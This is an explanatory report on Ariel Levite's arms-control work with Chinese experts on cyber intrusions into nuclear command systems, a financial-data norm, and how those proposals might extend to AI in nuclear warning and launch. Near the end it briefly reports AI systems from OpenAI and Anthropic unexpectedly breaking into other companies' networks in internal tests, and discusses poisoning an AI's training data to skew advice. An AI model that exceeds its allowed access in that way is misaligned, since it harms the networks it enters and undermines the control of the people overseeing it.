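# Ariel Levite on military AI norms and US-China dialogue

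## Levite's career and what he has published on military AI

Ariel (Eli) Levite is an Israeli specialist in nuclear policy and arms control. He spent about 25 years in the Israeli civil service and has worked since 2008 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. From 2017 he and a group of American and Chinese experts studied what could happen if one nuclear power hacked the computers another uses to control its nuclear weapons. Even an intrusion meant only for spying might set off a crisis that neither government intended. The group proposed several narrow promises that China and the United States could make to lower that risk.

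Nuclear-armed states are gradually adding artificial intelligence to the same warning and command systems, so the proposals are also relevant to military AI. But Levite is not an AI specialist, and his published work on military AI consists of a few passages in a seven-author paper from April 2021. Anyone who cites his position on the subject is citing those passages or extrapolating from his work on cyber weapons.

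### Career

Levite earned his doctorate at Cornell and worked for five years at Tel Aviv University's Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies before he entered government, according to the Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Ariel (Eli) Levite*. He headed the defence ministry's Bureau of International Security and Arms Control, a post equivalent to American assistant secretary, and served as deputy national security adviser for defence policy. His last government job, from 2002 to 2007, was principal deputy director general for policy at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so Levite had practical experience of nuclear secrecy before he wrote "Reflections on Nuclear Opacity" (2011).

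In September 2000, Levite took a two-year sabbatical at Stanford University, where he and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall led a project on "discriminate force", roughly, force whose effects an army can confine to its chosen target. Levite (2018) returned to this idea in a magazine interview, *Adopting Nuclear Experiences to the Cyber World*, where he compared cyber weapons with precision-guided missiles. Like the missiles, he said, cyber weapons promise exact effects at little risk to the attacker's own people, which may tempt states to use force sooner.

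Levite joined Carnegie in 2008. Since 2024 he has also been a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, according to the Delphi Forum's speaker page, *Ariel Levite*.

Carnegie's cyber research grew out of its nuclear research. Levite told his interviewer that the staff had spent eight years on a set of principles for nuclear power plants and six on the concept of a "nuclear firewall", and came to think they could use the same skills to work out rules for cyberspace. His method is still to write down what responsible conduct would look like and then persuade governments and companies to adopt it. *Promoting Responsible Nuclear Energy Conduct* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) does much the same for countries building or expanding civil nuclear power.

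### From a warning to a launch order

The work with China concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) also includes supporting equipment, even the power supply that command posts need to operate.

When a missile lifts off, an infrared sensor on a satellite detects the heat of its engine and sends a signal to a ground station. Some minutes later, when the missile has climbed above the horizon, a radar may give a second, independent reading. Officers at a warning centre compare the two and decide whether to believe them. If they do, they alert the country's leader, and advisers lay out the options. The leader's order then travels in code, over links built to survive an attack, to crews in silos, submarines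 or bombers, who check that it is genuine before acting.

People have had to intervene to break this chain. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the receiving station, correctly judged the warning to be a malfunction and told his superiors.

An intruder can do harm at every link, and Perkovich and colleagues sort the harm with a scheme from ordinary computer security. Availability is lost if a line is dead and the leader cannot reach the crews. Integrity is lost if someone alters the data, so that the warning centre sees missiles that do not exist or misses some that do. Confidentiality is lost if secrets leak, and the owner begins to wonder whether its forces could still survive a strike. Some damage needs no successful attack, because officers who merely suspect an intruder may stop trusting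 their screens. The victim also cannot easily tell a spy from a saboteur, since access that lets an intruder read a system is usually enough to wreck it.

### Two countries without a shared idea of stability

Nuclear planners use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking the other's nuclear forces first. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When each side knows the other has this ability, striking first is close to suicide. The United States bases its policy toward Russia on this mutual vulnerability, but Perkovich and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it had never accepted the same principle for China.

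One reason is that Washington has promised to protect several Asian allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. These allies worry that it would hesitate to defend them once China could threaten the existence of the United States, and an American admission of vulnerability would make them worry more. So the United States keeps open the option of "damage-limiting" attacks. The authors expect that in a war over an ally, it would probably attack China's retaliatory forces with cyber and conventional weapons first, and with nuclear weapons only in the most extreme circumstances. These attacks would be meant to give American and allied troops time to reverse China's gains.

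China sees this as preparation for a disarming first strike. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and it can deter an attack only if enough of that arsenal would survive to hit back. When the paper appeared, the United States and Russia together held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but American experts consider the pledge questionable and impossible to verify.

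American officials worry less about a surprise Chinese nuclear attack than about China using force against its neighbours and keeping American forces from coming to help. The two governments are thus largely preparing for different wars, and a step that reassures one can alarm the other. A bigger and more varied Chinese arsenal would make retaliation more certain, which in theory is stabilising, but American officials see its growth as an adverse trend.

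The same mismatch distorts how each side interprets a hack. Chinese experts told the group that China's arsenal is too small for a first strike against American forces, and they assumed that Washington knows this. They concluded that Chinese spying inside American NC3 should not look like the start of a nuclear war. Perkovich and colleagues think this reasoning leads China to underestimate the danger, because American analysts do not share its premises and would treat such an intrusion as a grave threat.

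Entanglement, the use of the same satellites, radars or command networks for both conventional and nuclear forces, adds to the trouble. China may already run its conventional and nuclear missiles through one command system, and some of its long-range radars may serve both. The Pentagon is linking the sensors and communications of all its services through Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme that defence officials have described as "intertwined" with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An attacker who wants to blind only the conventional forces may therefore blind the nuclear ones too, perhaps without knowing it.

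### Norms, promises and unofficial talks

Levite's work is about what two such governments might still agree on, and the proposals differ in how much each government would have to do. A norm is a shared expectation, not necessarily legally binding, about how states should behave. For military AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed, as an example.

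Levite argued that norms are worth seeking even between states that suspect each other of planning a first strike: "Norms and distrust always co-exist in some form." In his view, norms are useful between two extremes: without suspicion nobody would need them, and under total distrust they are pointless or even harmful. He pointed to the nuclear field, where a good deal of cooperation has survived decades of crises despite continuing distrust. He was not fully confident that the same holds for cyberspace, but he was inclined to believe "something useful" was possible there.

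A restraint commitment is more specific, because a state promises not to do one particular thing, either unilaterally or in exchange for the same promise. China's no-first-use pledge is unilateral. A precedent for a reciprocal commitment is the 2015 understanding on cyberspace, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping undertook not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking. Its use as a model comes with a caveat, since by 2021 many in Washington alleged that China was no longer keeping to it.

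A confidence-building measure is less demanding because no state gives up a capability. Such measures, which include notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, make a state's conduct easier to predict. States developed them in the Cold War to avoid accidental and inadvertent war. The Chinese and American defence ministries already have a hotline, and the 2021 group suggested using it for cyber incidents that involve NC3.

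Governments can discuss all this in official talks, known as Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial and take place between experts from different countries, who often have links to their governments. The 2021 paper came out of a Track 2 exchange between Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Experts in these talks can try out ideas that serving officials could not voice, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

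### The published record

Levite has mostly examined how far the nuclear experience applies to cyber weapons, both on his own and with George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar who was then Carnegie's vice president for studies. They edited *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), a book of historical analogies. Levite gives his own, fairly sceptical view most concisely in the 2018 interview.

Levite called traditional arms control in cyberspace "practically impossible to contemplate". Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised eventual disarmament, while the rest renounced them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Levite thought very few important countries would now accept such an unequal bargain for cyber weapons, and that very few people believed inspectors could verify it. He thought an agency modelled on the International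 Atomic Energy Agency would also fail, because only governments belong to that agency and some of the most important players in cyberspace are companies. He had never expected much from the United Nations expert group on cyber norms, which broke up without a report in 2017.

Levite still thought governments should commit themselves not to launch premeditated cyber attacks that would cause widespread suffering and upset international stability, and that they should reduce the chance that a cyber operation leads to war by miscalculation. The second recommendation became the subject of the work with China. Much of his reasoning would also apply to AI, which is likewise dual-use software largely in private hands. However, he did not make that comparison in the interview and had no occasion to consider the features specific to AI.

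The texts he wrote with Chinese experts are more hopeful, perhaps because joint authorship requires it. *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (Levite and Lyu 2019) addressed a Chinese military readership in *China Military Science*, the leading journal of China's Academy of Military Science. Lyu Jinghua was a visiting scholar at Carnegie. She and Levite concede that cyber capabilities are mostly invisible and dual-purpose, that states regard them as highly usable, and that verification ranges from difficult to impossible. But they argue that the three aims of arms control hold for cyberspace even where the old instruments do not. Those aims are to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it comes and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. The article mentions AI only in passing, as one more technology over which the two countries distrust each other.

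The same pair wrote a shorter piece for American readers in The Cipher Brief soon after Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018. *Is there Common Ground in U.S.-China Cyber Rivalry?* contains an early version of the proposal that a few targets, including nuclear command and control, should be off limits.

Carnegie's website lists Perkovich as first author of the 2021 working paper that followed, but the paper's title page lists Levite first, so it is also cited as Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021). Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) appeared a year later in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a volume on what happens between the two countries when a government publicly names the state it holds responsible for a cyber attack.

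Levite has published very little on AI. A search by name through Carnegie, Belfer, *Survival*, Lawfare, Just Security and the press for 2022 to 2026 found nothing by him on military AI, though it could have missed a remark in a piece on another subject. In 2024 he wrote about the Gaza war, Iran's nuclear programme and the faulty CrowdStrike software update that paralysed companies around the world. *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2024) covers the risks of depending on a handful of cloud providers. *New Nuclear Responsibility* (Pendleton, Levite and Dalton) discusses AI only as a consumer of electricity, which technology companies want nuclear plants to supply.

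His stated position on military AI therefore rests on the 2021 joint paper, in which he and his co-authors warn that AI built carelessly into nuclear warning and command systems could make unintended escalation more likely. He has no known position on autonomous weapons or on AI that selects targets for conventional forces. His own views are hard to identify even in the joint paper, because it groups opinions by nationality and he was an Israeli on the American team. For example, it reports that Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise to keep out of core NC3 systems, while American experts found it inadvisable or impractical.

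## Narrow commitments: from financial data to nuclear command systems

Levite helped draft a narrow commitment on financial data before he worked on one about nuclear weapons. In March 2017, a week after the China project's first working meeting in Washington, he and two Carnegie colleagues asked the G20 to rule out cyber operations that falsify financial records. Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) chose this target in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* because nearly every government would suffer if people stopped trusting those records.

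### A norm for financial data

A state that accepted the norm would promise not to intentionally alter the data or algorithms of financial institutions, or knowingly support anyone who does. It would also promise to help, as far as its laws allow, when another state asks it to stop such an operation that runs through its territory or involves its citizens. The norm includes this duty because victims can seldom prove who attacked them. The duty also requires governments that profess to oppose these attacks to help stop them. Banks would have to meet existing security standards so that they do not rely on the pledge and neglect their defences.

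The proposal would let governments keep spying on banks. Intelligence agencies use financial data to track terrorist funding, money laundering and weapons proliferation, and Maurer and colleagues thought states would not accept a norm that forbade this. But the proposal would bar agencies from leaving behind hidden code that could corrupt the data. It also leaves out most attacks on availability, such as flooding a bank's website with traffic. These attacks are temporary and reversible, and the United Nations does something similar when it imposes sanctions on banks. Maurer and colleagues wanted the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to study availability later.

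Corrupted data is harder to repair. A 2017 MIT study, quoted on the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability* page, describes a "low and slow" attack on a bank's accounts. Such an attack is hard to spot, and the longer it lasts, the more of the bank's backups contain the false figures.

The United Nations norm of 2015 against damaging critical infrastructure applies only in peacetime, but the proposed norm against manipulating financial data would also apply in war. That could conflict with American doctrine, which treats assets that sustain a war effort, possibly including banks, as legitimate targets. To avoid this conflict, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) suggested in *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, a shorter version for the website Lawfare, that the United States could keep the option of attacking a bank building and give up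 only the option of tampering with the bank's records.

Levite and his co-authors expected states to comply out of self-interest. Damage to a power grid mostly stays in one country or its neighbourhood, but a bank that fails because its data has been corrupted can bring down banks in any country, including the attacker's. In 1914 Britain used its dominance of trade and finance to wage economic warfare on Germany, but abandoned the policy after three months because its own businesses protested and its allies pressured it. States have also largely kept to a 1929 convention against counterfeiting each other's currency. Levite and his co-authors reviewed cyber incidents at financial institutions between 2007 and 2016 and found almost no public evidence that states had manipulated data. The clearest exception was an attack, allegedly by North Korea, that wiped disks at South Korean banks.

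The norm may forbid only what most states already avoid. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser who made a similar proposal with Robert Knake in 2010, saw no harm in that. His company observed in a 2013 report that arms control often begins with promises not to do things nobody intended to do. Maurer and colleagues thought the restraint still worth writing down, because states that practise it would then have a firmer basis for acting together against those that do not.

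### Staying out of nuclear command systems

Nuclear command systems are a harder case than financial data, because a state at war might gain a great deal by disabling its enemy's. Yet the main proposal of Perkovich and colleagues is stricter than the financial norm in one respect, since it would forbid even spying. Spying on a bank's computers does little harm in itself, but a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system may mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. The 2017 paper also left open whether technicians could distinguish an intruder who only reads data from one who could corrupt it, and a ban on all entry would make that distinction unnecessary.

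China and the United States would promise not to make any cyber intrusion into the core of each other's NC3, and to take extra care that the effects of other cyber operations do not spread there. They could still collect intelligence on each other's nuclear forces by other means. The authors list four ways to put the promise into practice, starting with the most ambitious:

- Both governments agree on a general description of core NC3. It could cover command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, the weapons and their delivery systems, the links between all of these and the national leadership, and essential support such as power supplies.
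- Each government designates some parts of its own core NC3 as off limits and gives the other a list. One side can do this even if the other does not. A government that accepts the promise but keeps its list to itself has to tolerate accidental intrusions, which would not count as violations.
- Neither government discloses what its core NC3 consists of, but both take extreme care to avoid it. If one of them finds an intruder there and attributes it to the other, it notifies the other, which should withdraw at once unless it can give a reassuring explanation. A government that was not responsible could help to identify the real intruder.
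- Any of these arrangements applies only in peacetime, and lapses if fighting starts.

### An intruder in a shared ground station

A hypothetical case, not taken from the paper, shows what each option would require. An American ground station receives signals from early-warning satellites and forwards them both to crews who defend Pacific bases against conventional missiles and to the centre that watches for a nuclear attack. Technicians find an intruder in the station's computers and attribute the intrusion to China.

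Under a general description, the station is off limits if the two governments have agreed that shared facilities count. China should have found out what the station does before it went in, and stayed out if it was unsure. The United States has not had to reveal anything about this site, but it owes China the same restraint. That could put American forces at a disadvantage, because in a conventional war they would badly want to disrupt the command system that China's nuclear and conventional missiles may share.

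The list protects the station only if Washington named the station beforehand. Naming it would have told Beijing that a seemingly conventional site also carries nuclear warnings, and a list of things to avoid can also be used as a list of targets. If Washington left the station out to protect the secret, China may not have broken any promise.

Under notify-and-withdraw, American officials call their Chinese counterparts, perhaps on the defence hotline, and say that China appears to have trespassed. In doing so, they disclose that they caught the intruder and that the station matters. If China withdraws, it more or less admits the operation, which is awkward for a government that declines to discuss its offensive cyber capabilities. Even then, the Americans cannot be sure that the intruder left nothing behind.

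A promise that holds only in peacetime would no longer bind either government once the two navies were shooting at each other. Technicians would then have to guess whether an intruder meant to blind the missile defences or the nuclear warning centre. The peacetime version is probably the easiest to sign, but it would lapse just when a wrong guess would be most dangerous.

### Objections to the ban

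The Chinese experts generally welcomed the ban because they expected the United States to attack China's dual-use command systems if war broke out. They thought restraint would ease the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. They also had less to give up, since they doubted China could attack American NC3 as effectively.

The American experts objected to it for much the same reasons that the Chinese liked it. They assumed that China would start the conflict, and they did not want to give up a means of keeping China from escalating with conventional or nuclear missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word.

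Perkovich and colleagues reply that the potential harm from such intrusions could far exceed any benefit to deterrence. They add that many strategists believe neither country would gain from jeopardising the other's control of its nuclear forces, except in the most extreme circumstances. This is a good argument for restraint in peacetime and early in a crisis. It is weaker for a major war, because the American experts were thinking of those extreme circumstances.

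Spying complicates matters because it can also calm a crisis. An agency with access to the adversary's network may be able to report that no attack is coming, or that a nuclear alert is purely defensive. The authors accept this, but because the victim cannot easily tell a spy from a saboteur, they propose gathering the intelligence in some other way. Only people with access to the secret material could judge whether satellites and human sources could replace what hackers collect.

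The objection about verification is the hardest to meet. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government can prove that its hackers are absent from a network whose layout is secret. The authors concede that either side would find it extremely difficult to demonstrate its own restraint or check the other's. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese co-authors, told the South China Morning Post that a legal prohibition would be the best solution. But he thought it "very hard or nearly impossible" to trace an intruder, so each government could sign an agreement and still not know whether the other was abiding by it.

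Notify-and-withdraw avoids part of this problem, because the victim can watch how the suspect responds. But it does nothing about undetected intruders, and it favours whichever side is better at detection. The Chinese experts believed their country was the weaker side in cyberspace. The authors claim only that the options are worth analysing and revisiting from time to time.

The American experts preferred smaller steps. They wanted cyber operators, nuclear operators and policymakers to conduct classified studies of how operations against Chinese NC3 could go wrong, and to rehearse such cases in tabletop exercises. As an interim measure, the paper suggests that each government declare that it would treat interference with its NC3 as a grave threat, and that it knows the other would do the same. Leaders could convey this privately. The declarations would require no verification because neither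 side would be promising to refrain from anything.

### The Obama-Xi pledge as a precedent

China and the United States have already made each other one promise of this kind, the 2015 pledge on intellectual property. Obama announced it on 25 September, limiting it to theft "for commercial advantage", and Xi made a matching commitment in his own words, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Both sides also agreed to respond to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. A joint dialogue was to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well they did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The financial norm of 2017 also combines restraint with assistance.

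China agreed at least partly under pressure. In *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai recount that the Obama administration seemed ready to impose sanctions shortly before Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate.

At first the pledge appeared to work. The security company FireEye counted sixty network compromises in February 2013 by the China-based groups it tracked, and by May 2016 the figure was below ten. But the decline seems to have begun before the agreement. A reorganisation of the Chinese military's cyber units may have contributed as much as the pledge did, or the hackers may have become harder to trace.

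In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed theft. Beijing may always have planned to move the work from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise until the trade war left it with little to gain from keeping it.

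The wording made the dispute harder to resolve. A hacker who breaks into a defence contractor may be after military secrets, which both governments consider an acceptable target for spying, or may be helping a Chinese competitor. *Careful what you wish for*, a 2018 article from the Center for a New American Security, calls this a grey zone.

The episode suggests that Beijing and Washington can agree on something narrow during a dispute, but that the agreement may last only while both benefit from it. A ban on entering NC3 would at least depend on which systems a hacker enters, which is easier to establish than the hacker's motive. Entanglement restores some of the ambiguity, since the ground station in the example is both a nuclear and a conventional facility. Monitoring would also be harder. Private security firms could track the hacking of American companies and publish what they found,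 but no government is likely to let them do the same with its nuclear command network.

### Attack orders, satellites and third parties

Under the first of three further commitments in the 2021 paper, each government would declare that, in a conflict, only the authority that can order the use of nuclear weapons may decide to deliberately attack the other's nuclear weapons or NC3, by any means. Perkovich and colleagues write that leaders have always reserved this decision for themselves, but that it is not clear that the rule extends to cyber attacks. They also suggest that senior leaders accept responsibility for all such attacks by their cyber operators, even those they did not expressly authorise.

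Both countries have reasons to want this. American officials fear that China's top leaders do not supervise their hackers closely, while the Chinese were alarmed by changes in American cyber policy, including a 2018 presidential directive that reportedly made offensive operations easier to approve. The paper records no split between the national groups on this measure. It has little downside, since neither side gives up any option, but it could not prevent an operation against a conventional target from damaging NC3 by accident.

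The paper also reports no split over satellites. Under this commitment, the two governments would agree not to attack some or all of the space-based systems that provide strategic early warning. They could rule out only cyber attacks or every kind of attack, or they could ban spoofing, which feeds a system false signals, but still allow jamming, which drowns out the real ones. The authors think this may be more practical than a ban covering all of NC3, because neither side would have to explain where its NC3 begins and ends. One obstacle is that the United States openly seeks "space superiority", which China and Russia want to prevent. The commitment would protect the satellites in the example above, but not necessarily the ground station.

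The American and Chinese experts agreed that third parties could do great damage by making one country's attack look like another's. Russian hackers reportedly hijacked Iranian hackers' tools, and whoever attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false traces that pointed to North Korea. Under the proposed commitment, China and the United States would each control hackers who act under its direction, work from its territory or use tools it developed, and would restrain allies over whom it has considerable influence. The American experts said that such steps by China would help to build trust, but the Chinese experts doubted that the commitment was feasible in the political climate of the time.

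### Oversight at home

A government that expects nothing from the other side can still supervise its own hackers. Perkovich and colleagues recommend that each country review its cyber operations at five levels:

- Policy: a competent national authority considers how people at home and abroad would react if they discovered the operation.
- Technical: specialists estimate whether the tool will work as intended, whether its effects could spread, and whether someone could capture it and use it against its makers.
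- Operational: commanders confirm that an authorised chain of command stays in control throughout.
- Intelligence: officials weigh what they might learn against the sources and methods they would lose if the operation came to light.
- Legal: lawyers check both the tool and the planned operation against domestic and international law.

Either state could adopt all of this alone and in secret. Telling the other side about its procedures might provide some reassurance that nobody enters NC3 without very senior approval. But the reviews are limited by what the reviewers know. In the ground station case, Chinese officials at every level might have examined the plan and approved it, because American secrecy kept them from learning that the station had a nuclear role.

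Levite and Perkovich also argued for oversight under their own names. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, published by Defense One in April 2021, they ask senior political leaders to watch closely over any operation that penetrates highly sensitive systems. They say leaders should assume that the other side will eventually discover the operation, and consider how they would react if the roles were reversed. They also want independent "red teams" to look for flaws in the plan, because they consider it too dangerous to let the people who propose or conduct an operation review it themselves. Neither country, they write, needs to wait for the other before it starts. The joint paper mentions red teaming only briefly.

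None of the four mutual commitments appears in the article. The authors write as if governments will go on penetrating sensitive systems, and beyond the unilateral steps they ask only for "adult conversations" about what more the two countries could do. An opinion piece is short, so the omission does not prove that Levite had lost interest in a ban on intrusion. But it is consistent with the American experts' doubts, and it is the best available evidence of what he wanted governments to do first. The authors mention norms only when they suggest that leaders ask, before approving an operation, whether the precedent would strengthen or weaken rules that both countries should want to keep.

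## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

The commitments in the 2021 paper concern hackers, but officers face a similar problem when they doubt their own side's software and must decide quickly whether to believe what their screens show.

### What the 2021 paper says about AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are patchworks of old and new components, and even the few people cleared to see them struggle to understand how they fit together. Perkovich and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, and think it could make the systems harder for both their operators and adversaries to understand.

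The authors also think false alarms become more likely as algorithms enter NC3, though they do not explain how. In their scenario, a government that already suspects its rival and doubts its own defences may mistake a malfunction or human error for a cyber attack, or the fault may trigger a false warning of incoming missiles.

The paper also describes AI as a reaction to hacking. A government that has lost confidence in its NC3 may feel pressure to compensate by using AI in analysis and decision-making, or may turn to pre-delegation, which gives military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Together, these passages suggest a spiral that the authors do not state explicitly. Fear of intruders leads a state to add AI, the AI makes the system harder to understand, and officers then have more reason to suspect an intruder.

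The paper mentions automated launch only in a parenthesis about "Dead Hand". By the authors' account, Moscow developed and tested this system in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and presumably deployed it, so that nuclear weapons could launch automatically under extreme circumstances. They use it to illustrate how a measure meant to make NC3 more resilient can add to the danger. A government that fears losing its leaders, or their links to the forces, has a clear reason to want guaranteed retaliation, but automatic launch removes the people who might notice that the attack is not real. Dead Hand was not AI in the modern sense, and the authors do not predict a new version of it, but they warn against adding AI to NC3 "without great care".

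They also suggest that either country could reassure the other that it does not plan to enable much quicker launches, for example by fitting warheads to missiles in advance, pre-delegating launch authority, or practising launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's weapons have exploded. In 2021 this would have required China to give up fairly little, since it reportedly did not keep its land- and air-based nuclear forces ready to fire within minutes in peacetime. Submarine patrols were likely to complicate that.

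But immediately afterwards, the authors mention pre-delegation as a possible hedge in case hackers cut the links to the forces, and they refer readers elsewhere for its merits. A government could hardly offer the reassurance while keeping pre-delegation as a hedge. The paper contains a good argument for the reassurance, which is that leaders may be unable to take back delegated authority once an attack has disabled NC3.

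### Five steps to a launch

The chain from satellite to missile crew has five steps, and AI could enter at each of them:

- Detection: satellites and radars register a possible attack. AI could pick out faint signals and combine data from many sensors. But vision models sometimes "see" objects that are not there, as an article in War on the Rocks points out.
- Assessment: officers decide whether the warning is genuine, as Stanislav Petrov had to in 1983. AI could weigh conflicting readings and report how confident it is.
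- Options: advisers tell the leader what the forces can do. Commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses written by an algorithm, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.
- Authorization: the leader decides. Nobody has seriously proposed giving this step to a computer, writes the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*).
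- Transmission: the order travels to the crews. AI could help to confirm people's identity, for instance by their gait. Dead Hand, as the 2021 paper describes it, would have automated both authorization and transmission.

Published figures for the time available are scarce. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science put the traditional American decision process at 15 to 30 minutes and wrote that AI could cut it to 90 seconds or less (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, citing a New York Times review). They did not break these figures down by step. The figures are a Chinese estimate of what the United States could do, not evidence of an American plan.

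The time leaders have to decide on a nuclear launch depends heavily on how their country intends to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for Arms Control Today, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) puts it at "mere minutes" for launch on warning but days or weeks in some other situations. A country confident that enough of its forces would survive an attack can wait to see whether the attack is real. Giving up launch on warning could therefore give leaders far more time than faster software would.

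It is unclear how much AI is already used in nuclear warning and launch decisions. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Yet he quoted the head of US Strategic Command telling senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people. By February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both China and the United States were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

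### What a pledge of human control covers

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, distinguishes this decision from the use of AI within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the leaders' statement did not address. Read narrowly, the statement covers authorization and leaves the other four steps open.

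Lin writes that this would allow software to process the satellite and radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and send the leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. A human would still be "in the loop", but would know only what the software had reported.

The United States used broader wording in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used similar language in a joint paper that year. "Informing" should cover assessment and options, and "executing" should cover transmission, although "critical" is open to interpretation. Similar wording appeared in a draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention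 nuclear weapons.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants China and the United States to agree on a shared definition. He fears that without one, both could use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

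### Applying the 2021 commitments to AI

Perkovich and colleagues do not apply their commitments to AI, and no known text by Levite does either, so any such application is an extrapolation.

The closest they come to a norm of human control is their rule that only the authority able to order nuclear use may decide on a deliberate attack on NC3. In every known system that authority is a national leader or a group of leaders, so the rule would in effect also keep software from making the decision. But it covers only attacks on the other side's systems, not how a country launches its own weapons.

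The rule also doesn't cover unintended effects on NC3, which AI could increase. Lin imagines an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. The country attacked could see this as a strategic threat, especially if the satellites also served its nuclear forces.

The authors also suggest that leaders answer even for attacks they did not expressly authorise, which would close part of this gap. If this rule also applied to AI, a government could not excuse an intrusion by saying that its software had acted on its own. That excuse is now plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026).

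Others have since proposed an explicit rule for AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued in September 2026 that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's NC3, AsiaOne reports. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously or decides by itself to use nuclear weapons. The second goes beyond the 2021 rule because it also covers a country's own launch decision.

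The ban on intrusion is harder to adapt. An adversary who corrupts the data used to train an AI system can skew its advice, and the operators may not notice because such systems are opaque. Su and colleagues list this among the dangers for decision support. The adversary could corrupt the data at a contractor, without entering any computer that either government regards as core NC3. Notify-and-withdraw would not help much either, because withdrawing does not repair a model already trained on false data. To cover this case, the two governments would have to put training data and suppliers off limits, which would reveal more about how their systems work.

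Some of the paper's advice would leave less room for AI. Participants thought China could make its NC3 more resilient by relying less on digital components and minimising its links to the internet, and that others might recognise this as stabilising.

### Leaders who rely on machine advice

A leader may formally make the launch decision but have little control over it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion too much. Shanahan expects this bias to be worse in a crisis, when information is ambiguous and time is short.

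Lin illustrates the danger with a false alarm in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. He argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond the data to recognize the false alarm.

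A more recent case, outside NC3, occurred in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the report was false and an analyst had used AI to produce it. Biddle stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. The story rests on four anonymous sources, however, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, so it is uncertain how much the model contributed to the error. The case does support Shanahan's warning that AI in ordinary intelligence work can shape a nuclear crisis without leaders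 knowing it was involved.

Defenders of human control can answer that such failures are a reason to define human control better. Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Governments could go further and require an officer to check each warning against a source that the AI has not processed. This would give the officer independent evidence for judging the warning, and it would have been the right precaution in 1979. The check works only if there is time for it, which is another argument against launch on warning.

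### Verifying a limit on AI

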